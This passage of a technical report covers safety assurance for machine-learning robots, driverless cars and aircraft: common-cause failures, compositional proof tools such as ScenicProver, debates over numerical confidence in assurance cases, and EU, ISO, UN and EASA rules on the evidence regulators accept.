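2. During operation, one set of monitors checks the assumptions and another tracks a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption fails, or confidence drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened.
3. After a change to the machine, the software sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then plan new proofs, simulations or reviews, starting with the claims that matter most for safety or cost least to repair.

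In the school-bus case, the claim would have been that the car stays stopped until the bus retracts its stop arm. The first incident, on 22 September, would have called that claim into question regardless of the average crash rate. But someone would have had to write the claim and build a monitor that could recognise a violation.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have demonstrated only the first stage. Their example is a wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. A software tool redraws the matching part of the argument when results change in PRISM, the probability checker also used in the delivery-vehicle study. Engineers have to link the other verification program's results by hand. The monitoring and update stages exist only as a design, so there is no evidence yet of how many false alarms they would raise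 or whether they would catch a bad update sooner.

Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping a version history of the specifications that connect a model to the rest of the machine, and updating them along with the model, its training data and its operating domain. This would at least let a reviewer see which version each piece of evidence applies to. They also list certification over a system's lifetime as an open research problem.

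### Records for factory and humanoid robots

Waymo's comparison needs counts of crashes and miles. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

Public injury data for factory robots similarly can't be used to calculate an injury rate. US employers must report work-related deaths, amputations, eye losses and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which publishes many of the reports. Some describe injuries from robots, but they don't include how many hours similar robots ran without hurting anyone. The company figures described earlier for the humanoids Apollo and Digit include neither hours worked nor injuries.

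A useful record would list operating hours, injuries, near misses and protective stops, along with the software version and the conditions. Waymo's mileage amounts to about 11 million hours of driving at an average of 25 miles per hour. About 1,240 robots running continuously would accumulate as many hours in a year. If their protective stops had no dangerous failures in that time, and people had walked into the robots' path often enough to test them, the record would support a claim of performance level d but not level e.

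## Can proofs, tests and monitors be combined into one claim?

Suppose a learned controller issues a dangerous command once every 100 hours, and a checker misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, dangerous commands get through at a rate of 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years of continuous running. But suppose a tenth of the dangerous commands have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, such as glare in a camera that both use. Those commands alone get through at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ per hour, or about once every six weeks, which is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

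### Common-cause failure

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The table shows how quickly it takes over.

| Dangerous commands whose cause also blinds the checker | Undetected dangerous commands per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 years |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6 weeks |
| All | 10⁻² | 4 days |

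At 10%, even improving the checker until it missed only one in a million of the other commands would cut the total rate by less than 1%.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication, calibration and power among the things redundant parts may share. A safety filter that relies on the robot model's own attention, like one described earlier, shares part of that model. If engineers know nothing about the overlap, they can safely claim only the rate in the last row of the table, which assumes the checker prevents no failures.

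Engineers can avoid assuming that the controller and checker fail independently by testing the checker on the controller's own dangerous commands, with the sensor data from the same moment. The measured miss rate then includes the effect of shared causes, such as glare. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below one in 1,000, they would need the checker to catch 2,995 such commands in a row, which would take about 300,000 hours of operation. Testing with artificial faults at random times would be much quicker, but the faults would rarely coincide with glare, so the tests would probably miss the failures it causes.

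### Contracts between parts

The checker is a backup, and the machine fails only if both parts do. Most parts of a machine form a chain instead, in which every link has to work. Engineers can describe each link with an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G) in which the part promises the property G as long as the assumption A holds. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the contracts might be:

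- Perception: the estimated distance to the car ahead is within 0.1 metres of the true distance.
- Control: if the estimated distance is at most the danger threshold plus 0.1 metres, the controller commands full braking.
- Brakes: full braking lowers the speed by a stated amount at each time step.

The extra 0.1 metres in the second contract covers the error that the first allows. If the true distance falls to the danger threshold, the estimate is at most 0.1 metres higher, so the controller still brakes. If developers retrain the camera network, they need to repeat only the perception tests.

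A contract holds automatically whenever its assumption is false. If the perception contract assumed clear weather, every foggy run would satisfy it, however wrong the distance estimate was. So someone has to show that each assumption follows from another part's guarantee or from the operating domain.

### ScenicProver

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines such contracts even when the evidence for them is of different kinds. An engineer uses it in five steps:

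1. Describe the surroundings in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. The program sets how often each kind of weather or width of car occurs.
2. Divide the machine into components with stated inputs and outputs. A component can be readable code or a neural network that nobody can inspect.
3. Write a contract for each component in temporal logic.
4. Supply evidence for each contract. From simulated trials, the tool calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the contract gets a probability of 1. The engineer can also assume a probability, for example from a supplier's specification.
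5. Combine the results. The tool prints an assurance case that traces the top claim down to each test, proof and assumption.

Step 5 uses the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least:

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This rule doesn't require the failures to be independent. But the tool treats the two pieces of evidence as independent when it multiplies their confidence levels, so 99.9% and 99.9% become 99.8%. This has almost no effect here, because adding the two 0.1% doubts, which doesn't require independence, also leaves 99.8% confidence. Neither calculation allows for an unrealistic simulator, which could invalidate every test at once. Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

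### A braking car and a drone

In the main case study, a simulated car starts from a standstill, drives at up to 5.4 metres per second (19 km/h) and must always stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The camera represents a learned system, but the simulation generates its readings by adding random noise to the true distance, without running a neural network on images.

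The Lean proof assumes that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. For example, if the true distance is 12 metres and the readings are 11.95, 12.05 and 40, the median is 12.05. Because the proof covers these conditions, the simulator can be used to test the others.

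| | Tests only | Tests and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Further runs covered by the proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Runs with a wrong distance | 220 | 197 |
| Perception correct, at least | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Brakes correct, at least (assumed) | 99% | 99% |
| Whole car safe, at least | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Each column represents eight hours of simulation. With the proof, the tool needed only 15 minutes to beat eight hours of plain testing.

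The published counts cast doubt on that gain, however. About 66% of the runs fell outside the conditions that the proof covers. If the simulated sensors met the guarantees that the proof assumes, all 220 errors in the first test came from those runs, an error rate of about 9%. The second test found an error rate of only 5.4% in the same conditions, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the sensors sometimes failed to meet those guarantees, or the two tests differed in some other way. In the first case, the 94.59% figure is wrong even though the proof is valid.

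The result also depends on how common the easy conditions are. If the proof covers a share *s* of all runs, perception is correct with a probability of at least:

s · 1 + (1 − s) · 0.9334

The second number is the lower bound from the tests outside the proof's conditions. With *s* = 0.34, this gives 95.6%, but in a rainier place, where *s* might be 0.10, it gives 94.0%. The Scenic program therefore needs its own evidence, such as weather records.

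The other case study is a drone that must stay more than 1 metre from a wall and from the floor. Its speed limit falls as it approaches either surface, as in the rule v ≤ α·h for the robot in the section on safety filters. In the plain test, 1,752 runs without a failure showed that the drone was safe in at least 99.61% of runs, with 99.9% confidence. With assumed limits on wind and sensor errors, a proof covered 1,980 runs and the simulator tested another 1,738, again without a failure. This raised the lower bound on safe runs to 99.81%, which halves the upper bound on the failure rate.

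The researchers wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took a long time, while Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statement to prove directly from the contract, and Lean checks the proof, so the agent can't substitute an easier statement. But writing proofs faster doesn't make their assumptions about sensors and wind more reliable.

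### Adding a proof to an estimate

The same addition works for any proof that depends on a model. In the section on proofs, a car stayed within 1 metre of the centre of its lane as long as its sensor was wrong by at most 0.4 metres and no gust moved it more than 0.3 metres in one step. The chance that it strays further on a trip is therefore at most:

P(sensor error ever exceeds 0.4 m) + P(a gust ever exceeds 0.3 m)

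Suppose engineers have recordings of 3,688 trips in which the sensor error never exceeded its limit, and wind records equivalent to 36,887 trips in which no gust exceeded its limit. By the zero-failure formula, the probability of exceeding the limit on a trip is at most 0.1% for sensor error and 0.01% for gusts, each with 97.5% confidence. The probability that at least one of them exceeds its limit on a trip is therefore at most 0.11%, with at least 95% confidence.

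Without any proof, 2,722 trips in which the car stayed within 1 metre would support the same claim. So the proof doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed in this example, but it changes what the engineers need to measure. They can record sensor errors while a person drives, and reuse that data for a new controller once they have repeated the proof for it.

As with the uncertainty alarms described earlier, the probabilities have to cover whole trips, not single readings. If a sensor exceeds its limit in 0.1% of readings and takes ten readings a second, the union bound reaches 100% after 100 seconds and is no longer informative. The true risk may be far lower because errors often come in clusters, but confirming that would require records of complete trips. Li and colleagues urge researchers to state the uncertainty in their assumptions in a structured way, and this calculation requires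 such figures.

### Should confidence in the argument be a number?

The 94.59% for the braking car is a claimed frequency. An assessor also has to decide how much confidence to place in the argument behind it, including the sensor guarantees and the Scenic program. Some researchers want to express that confidence as a probability too.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a historical reason for quantifying confidence in an assurance argument. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Numbers also help a team decide how much evidence to collect for functions that pose different levels of risk. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk calculations despite engineers' serious concerns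 about how the rocket's seals would behave in the cold.

In their method, reviewers first check the logic of the argument and deal with possible defeaters. They assign probabilities to the claims only after that, working upwards through the argument. The rule for combining the probabilities depends on how the claims relate to each other. The table shows the results of several rules for three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

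| How the claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, overlap unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 55% |
| All must be true, independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| All must be true, and each makes the next more likely | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important hazard | Average | 85% |
| All address the same doubts | Largest of the three | 90% |
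| Each supports the conclusion in its own independent way | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

The same three starting numbers can leave a remaining doubt of anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, so the result comes mostly from a judgement about how the claims depend on one another. That judgement was also wrong in the opening example.

Bloomfield and Rushby include that judgement as a separate claim, but their rule for it can give odd results. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in a claim because of testing and 90% confident in it because of an analysis of the code. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent, the method multiplies by 0.9 and gives 89.5%. Adding the code analysis has made the assessor less confident than testing alone did, even though the tests would still support the claim if the two were not independent.

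For more complicated relationships, they recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain statement to the ones it affects. In their software testing example, faulty software may pass because the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each result is right, is wrong. By their figures, the chance that faulty software passes falls from 33% to 13% if the specification is required to be easy to test. A team can use this kind of experiment to find where more evidence would help most.

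Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation also shows how easy it is to miss an error in a precise figure. In their table, faulty software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one. The overall rate must lie between those two values, so it can't be 33%, and the inputs they list give about 14%. They describe those inputs as "plucked from the air" and care more about the relationships than the values, so the slip doesn't undermine their method, but in a real safety case someone might have relied on the wrong figure.

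### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability doesn't distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Subjective logic does, by dividing an opinion into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are:

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies subjective logic to whole arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, using different operations for independent and dependent evidence. Suppose one report describes eight successful trials, which gives a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20. A second report on eight new successful trials raises the belief to 0.89 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.11. If the second report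 describes the same eight trials, the operation for dependent evidence leaves both values unchanged. The method handles both cases correctly, but an analyst still has to determine whether the evidence is independent. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the approach to machines in operation, updating belief and uncertainty as new data arrive.

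### The case against the numbers

The most detailed criticism is in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA. They examined 12 techniques and found that nine gave implausible answers in at least one example.

Graydon and Holloway tested techniques for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. Under one technique, an argument covering 21 hazards scored 0.801 for safety. When they replaced the good evidence for one hazard with evidence that the protection had failed, the score fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the machine or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.079. With another technique, they reduced confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence in the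 system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not apply to their method because it begins with a logical review. A hazard with failed evidence would stop the argument there, before anyone calculated a score. This is a good defence of the whole method, but not of its arithmetic. With equal weights, their averaging rule for separate hazards also gives 0.765 for the first example, so the score alone would not reveal the failed hazard.

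The same weakness could affect the self-reopening safety cases that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose. They don't prescribe an average, but suppose a team averaged the scores for 30 hazards, each 0.99, and set the threshold for reopening the claim at 0.95. If one hazard's score fell to 0.05, the average would still be 0.959 and the claim would stay closed. A separate threshold for each hazard would avoid this.

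Practitioners seem to share the critics' doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom only one spoke positively about numerical methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

Qualitative review has weaknesses too, as the Nimrod safety case showed, and nobody has run the experiments that would settle which approach catches more faults. For now, the numbers are most useful for finding which doubt matters most. A team can vary each input and each assumption about dependence, then investigate the ones that change the answer. Requiring a minimum score to approve a machine would be much harder to justify, because the score can depend on how someone grouped the hazards.

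### Evidence with different limits

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common-cause failure and the different conditions under which each piece is valid. It recommends linking the pieces through explicit claims and assumptions instead of merging them into a single score.

Suppose the developers of a warehouse robot have a proof that its arm can always stop in time at speeds up to 1 m/s with loads up to 2 kg. They also have 2,995 failure-free trials of its person detector in bright light, and a year of injury-free operation with an older gripper. Even if each result is sound, the proof and the trials together support a claim only for bright light, speeds up to 1 m/s and loads up to 2 kg. The year of operation adds little until someone shows that the new gripper is no more dangerous than the old one.

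The results may also depend on one another. If the developers measured the stopping distance for the proof with the same camera that the person detector uses, a calibration error could make both the proof too optimistic and the detector too slow. An assurance case can address this by including a separate claim that the shared camera is correctly calibrated, with a calibration record as evidence. For the controller and checker at the start of this section, the equivalent claim is that at most one dangerous command in 1,000 has a cause that also prevents the checker from detecting it. Without evidence for that claim, the case should not use the figure of 10⁻⁵.

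## What evidence do regulators and standards accept?

The kind of machine determines who decides whether evidence like the warehouse robot's is good enough. In the European Union, the maker of a factory robot usually judges its own evidence and keeps it on file. The maker of a driverless car or an aircraft generally has to convince a government authority. The rules also differ in the evidence they require, which may be a failure rate, a safety argument or a record of how the engineers worked.

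### Machinery in the European Union

From 20 January 2027, robots sold in the EU must comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. (The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) gives 14 January, which the EU later corrected.) The regulation also covers forklifts and separately sold safety components, including software, but excludes most cars and aircraft.

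The manufacturer has to show that its machine meets a list of essential health and safety requirements. It starts with a risk assessment, which has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and then removes or reduces each risk. Neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control logic may lead to a hazardous situation. Further requirements apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy:

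- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Its safety software must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

These requirements don't specify failure rates. Those come from harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU has officially listed as a way to comply. Authorities presume that a machine built to such a standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show in its technical file that the method satisfies the law.

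Annex I of the regulation determines who checks the evidence.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Most robots, including humanoids | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B | Devices that detect people, circular saws | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise an outside body |
| Annex I, Part A | Machine learning with self-evolving behaviour that ensures a safety function, vehicle lifts | Always an outside body |

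The outside body is called a notified body, and a national government designates it. It can examine a sample of the product, assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify a single unit. If the learned safety system is built into a robot, the notified body has to assess only that system.

### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning while the machine runs clearly has it, but most networks stop learning before installation, and their weights stay fixed until the next update. Whether these frozen networks count is disputed.

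Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that they do, because a frozen network's behaviour still came from an adaptive process and is still hard to predict. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* uses a working definition that covers learning before and during operation. The institute has a certification body that carries out these examinations, and Intertek sells related services, so both would gain business from the broad reading.

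Some of the text does support them. In the preamble, the European Union justifies outside assessment by citing characteristics such as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that is still learning.

The narrow reading takes "self-evolving" in its ordinary sense, which excludes fixed weights because they don't evolve. The preamble also exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can't learn. The risk assessment has to include hazards that may arise later from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, a phrase that seems to describe changes after sale. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, raises a similar concern, that a robot might learn behaviour outside the limits of its original risk assessment.

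However, the exemption continues with "and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Programmers write a scanner's rules, but a network learns to recognise people through training. A frozen network therefore meets the first half of the exemption but arguably not the second. The broad reading fits the law's purpose better, while the narrow one fits the word "evolving" better. A manufacturer that chooses the narrow reading risks an authority or a court disagreeing after the robots are on sale.

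The choice of reading matters less for a camera sold separately as a person detector. Such devices are in Part B, so the manufacturer can avoid outside assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Established safety standards barely cover neural networks, so the manufacturer would probably need a notified body under either reading. The choice matters more when a robot maker builds the same network into its own robot. Part B doesn't list robots, so under the narrow reading the robot maker could do its own assessment of the detector.

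### A learned controller behind a conventional stop

Part A applies only when machine learning ensures a safety function, which the regulation defines as a function that serves a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk. For example, if a vision-language-action model controls an arm that sorts brackets, and a conventional laser scanner stops the arm when someone approaches, the model does not ensure that protection, however large or unpredictable it is.

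| Robot | Does machine learning ensure a safety function? | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| A learned model moves the arm, and a laser scanner stops it | No | The manufacturer |
| A built-in network detects people and stops the arm, and keeps learning in use | Yes | A notified body, for the detector |
| The same detector with frozen weights | Yes, but it may not count as self-evolving | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the reading |
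| A frozen learned policy lowers a legged robot to a seat when someone approaches | Probably | The same dispute |

This follows the logic of runtime assurance, but it depends heavily on the manufacturer's list of hazards. A scanner doesn't stop a robot from stacking heavy parts so badly that they fall on someone an hour later. If the manufacturer relies on the learned model to prevent that, the model is arguably ensuring a safety function. The manufacturer has a commercial reason not to describe it that way, and if the manufacturer does its own assessment, no outside body checks the description before the robot goes on sale.

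### Planned updates

The regulation counts a change to a machine as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, requires new guards or other protective measures, and wasn't foreseen or planned by the manufacturer. A planned software update therefore falls outside the definition, even if it turns out to make the machine more dangerous. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a planned update, although it concerned a car.

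Other duties partly fill this gap. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the machine's intended evolution, and the control system must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If a notified body has approved a type of machine, the manufacturer must also report changes that may affect its compliance. The version log would at least let an investigator match an accident to the software that was running, which is often impossible with pooled operating records.

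### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also going to apply to machinery. It classifies an AI safety component as high-risk if the product containing it needs third-party assessment. The maker of a learned protective stop would have had to satisfy both laws.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

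The new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Manufacturers would need evidence about training data and performance in use, which the present requirements barely mention. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

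The dispute over frozen networks also affects which AI systems the new rules will cover. The Commission's requirements will apply to systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and that classification still depends on third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a robot doesn't need assessment by a notified body, the new requirements probably won't cover it either.

In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the machinery change as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes for the whole package, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

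Trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the change leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and the forklift keeps no record that would show the driver why.

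The two-year gap is smaller than it appears. The AI Act's requirements for AI built into other regulated products also start on 2 August 2028, so machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission is late. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require the forklift to be able to record its safety decisions, if its brake counts as self-evolving. But the regulation provides for these records only so that a national authority can check compliance, so the driver in the example might have no right under this law to see them.

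Ståhl and Romani also worry that the definition of "safety component" is narrowing. Under the Omnibus, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only assists users or improves performance doesn't qualify on that ground, so a forklift maker might be tempted to sell automatic braking as driver assistance. Relabeling shouldn't be enough to avoid the definition, because it also covers components whose failure would endanger people, but there could still be disputes about whether an assistance feature's failure would do so.

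### Performance levels in robot standards

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose current edition appeared in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including grippers and guards. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American version. A manufacturer or installer may have to show an inspector, insurer or customer that it has followed the standard.

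These standards require a performance level or an equivalent measure for each safety function. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes explicit many of these requirements that the previous edition only implied. A common requirement is performance level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

The failure rate calculated under ISO 13849-1 covers only hardware failures. For software, the standard instead requires a disciplined process of specification, review and testing. An assessor can therefore approve a protective stop at performance level d without seeing a measured failure rate for its code. This is reasonable for code that a reviewer can read, but not for a trained network.

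*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. For example, IEC 61508-3, a general standard for safety software, recommends against AI-based fault correction at all but the lowest of its four integrity levels.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well existing methods fit:

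- Class I: engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the properties they need.
- Class III: nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

A small network with a proof about its outputs might belong in Class I or II, but a vision-language-action model used to detect people would be hard to place outside Class III.

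The report also assigns usage levels. Level A covers AI inside a safety function, and level B covers AI that only helps engineers develop one. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on it.

The difference between C and D matters for a learned controller behind a conventional stop. Suppose the stop fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. If the robot moves dangerously close to a person once a day, the stop fails about once in 270 years. If an erratic model makes the robot do this ten times an hour, day and night, the stop fails about once in 14 months. The stop gives much less protection in the second case, although it has not changed. So a manufacturer still needs evidence about how the learned controller behaves, even if its stop meets level d.

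TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are still preparing TS 22440, a series of technical specifications that will develop the subject further. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

### Humanoids without a standard

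In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarised a guide to five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and mobile legged robots, none of which had been published. The closest fit for a humanoid that walks around a factory is ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, and it had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, on service robots, was in its final approval stage. The robot's use determines which standard fits, so the same humanoid could need different evidence on a production line and in a care home.

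Manufacturers can sell humanoid robots in the EU even though there is no standard for them. Harmonised standards are voluntary and Annex I doesn't list humanoids, so a manufacturer can assess its own robot unless a learned safety function requires a notified body. The manufacturer must explain in its technical file how it has reduced dangers such as a fall, but there is no agreed test that it can cite or that an inspector can use to check the explanation.

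Oddly, a manufacturer that builds a circular saw without following the relevant standards needs an outside assessment, while one that builds a humanoid for which no specific standard exists may not. The Commission could change this by adding humanoids to Annex I. The regulation puts a category in Part A of that annex if the category presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Walking robots that weigh as much as a person could plausibly present such a risk and meet both conditions.

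China is planning standards on a much larger scale. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from the industry ministry that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028. The draft covers test methods, capability grades, industrial use and safety governance, and calls for standards on ethics and social-impact assessment. It was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026.

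The number of planned standards is little indication of how strict they will be. Deployment is also going ahead without them. In June, Chinese authorities launched an initiative to put humanoids into regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026 and to build the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand.

### Driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of a UN Regulation, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported at the time that the framework should enter into force about a month later. Countries that use the Global Technical Regulation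 still have to put it into their national rules.

The manufacturer has to provide several kinds of evidence, which UNECE's *ADS* (2026) and UN News list:

- A safety case arguing that the system can perform the entire driving task safely.
- An audited safety management system that covers development, operation and everything in between.
- Results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the test environments are credible.
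- Monitoring and reports after deployment, supported by a data recorder in each vehicle.

This list comes closer than any machinery rule to the mix of evidence described in earlier sections, but it leaves the hard decisions to the assessors. For instance, a manufacturer could show that its simulator predicts average crash rates well, but an authority would still have to ask whether it predicts which situations cause crashes. The audit is similarly limited, because a company can follow a careful release process and still send out a bad update.

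An automated system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Most crash statistics, including the comparison behind Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, use the average driver instead. If competent and careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, the reduction relative to them would be 64%. Waymo's cars would do worse than these drivers only if the drivers' injury crash rate were less than 18% of the average.

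But the comparison with a competent and careful driver also applies to particular situations, where an average doesn't help. Such a driver rarely steers between cones into a lane where people are working, so a car that does so repeatedly falls short in that situation even if it has very few crashes overall. The rule gives no figure for how often is too often, so the manufacturer and the authority have to agree on what a competent and careful driver would do.

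Two other documents help manufacturers prepare this evidence. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a required mileage or crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends established car safety methods to AI, including training data, model development and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full ISO standard. Neither is law, but a regulator or customer could ask a manufacturer to follow them.

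### Aircraft

Civil aviation in the EU has its own safety law and agency, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The AI Act's main high-risk requirements don't apply directly to aircraft, but under the Omnibus, the EU has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

EASA's most detailed guidance on machine learning is a concept paper from March 2024. It covers AI that assists a person (level 1) and AI that works with a person as a team (level 2), but not more independent systems (level 3). The guidance applies only if training has finished and the weights are frozen when EASA approves the system. By contrast, under one reading of the machinery rules, freezing a network could exempt a robot maker from outside assessment.

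An applicant following EASA's guidance paper has to show that the data represent the operating domain, that the network performs well on data it hasn't seen, and that the version on the aircraft behaves like the version the engineers trained. EASA calls this learning assurance. The paper is not legally binding. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which would give this approach a firmer legal basis.

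Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, began work in 2019 on a joint process for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation. The document, ARP6983/ED-324, was still a draft in late 2025.

On a large passenger aircraft, a failure that would probably destroy it has to be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with tests would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or a century of flying by ten thousand aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each.

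Authorities assign software a development assurance level according to how bad a failure would be, rather than asking developers to demonstrate a failure rate. The level determines how much specification, review and testing the developers must do. At the highest level, engineers trace every requirement to code and measure in detail how much of the code's logic their tests exercise. They learn very little about a neural network from code coverage, so learning assurance has to supply different evidence without weakening the standard. Whether it does is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe a failure rate of one in a billion hours during development.

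### A number or an argument?

Some engineers and regulators want a fixed numerical target for driverless cars. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at the driving-systems company Mobileye proposed a limit of one death per billion hours of driving, which they estimated was about a thousand times safer than human driving. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles give a less demanding indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours.

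The strongest reason for a numerical target is that it fixes the acceptable level of risk before any company applies for approval. Every applicant then faces the same limit, which a persuasive safety case can't change. A number also avoids the verbal ambiguity that Bloomfield and Rushby warn about, which affects phrases such as "unreasonable risk".

These targets are hard to verify by driving. Supporting the EU's indicative figure with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The Mobileye target would take 75 billion miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted that no company could drive far enough before release. They proposed formal rules for keeping a safe distance instead, so their number depends on a model of how cars and drivers behave.

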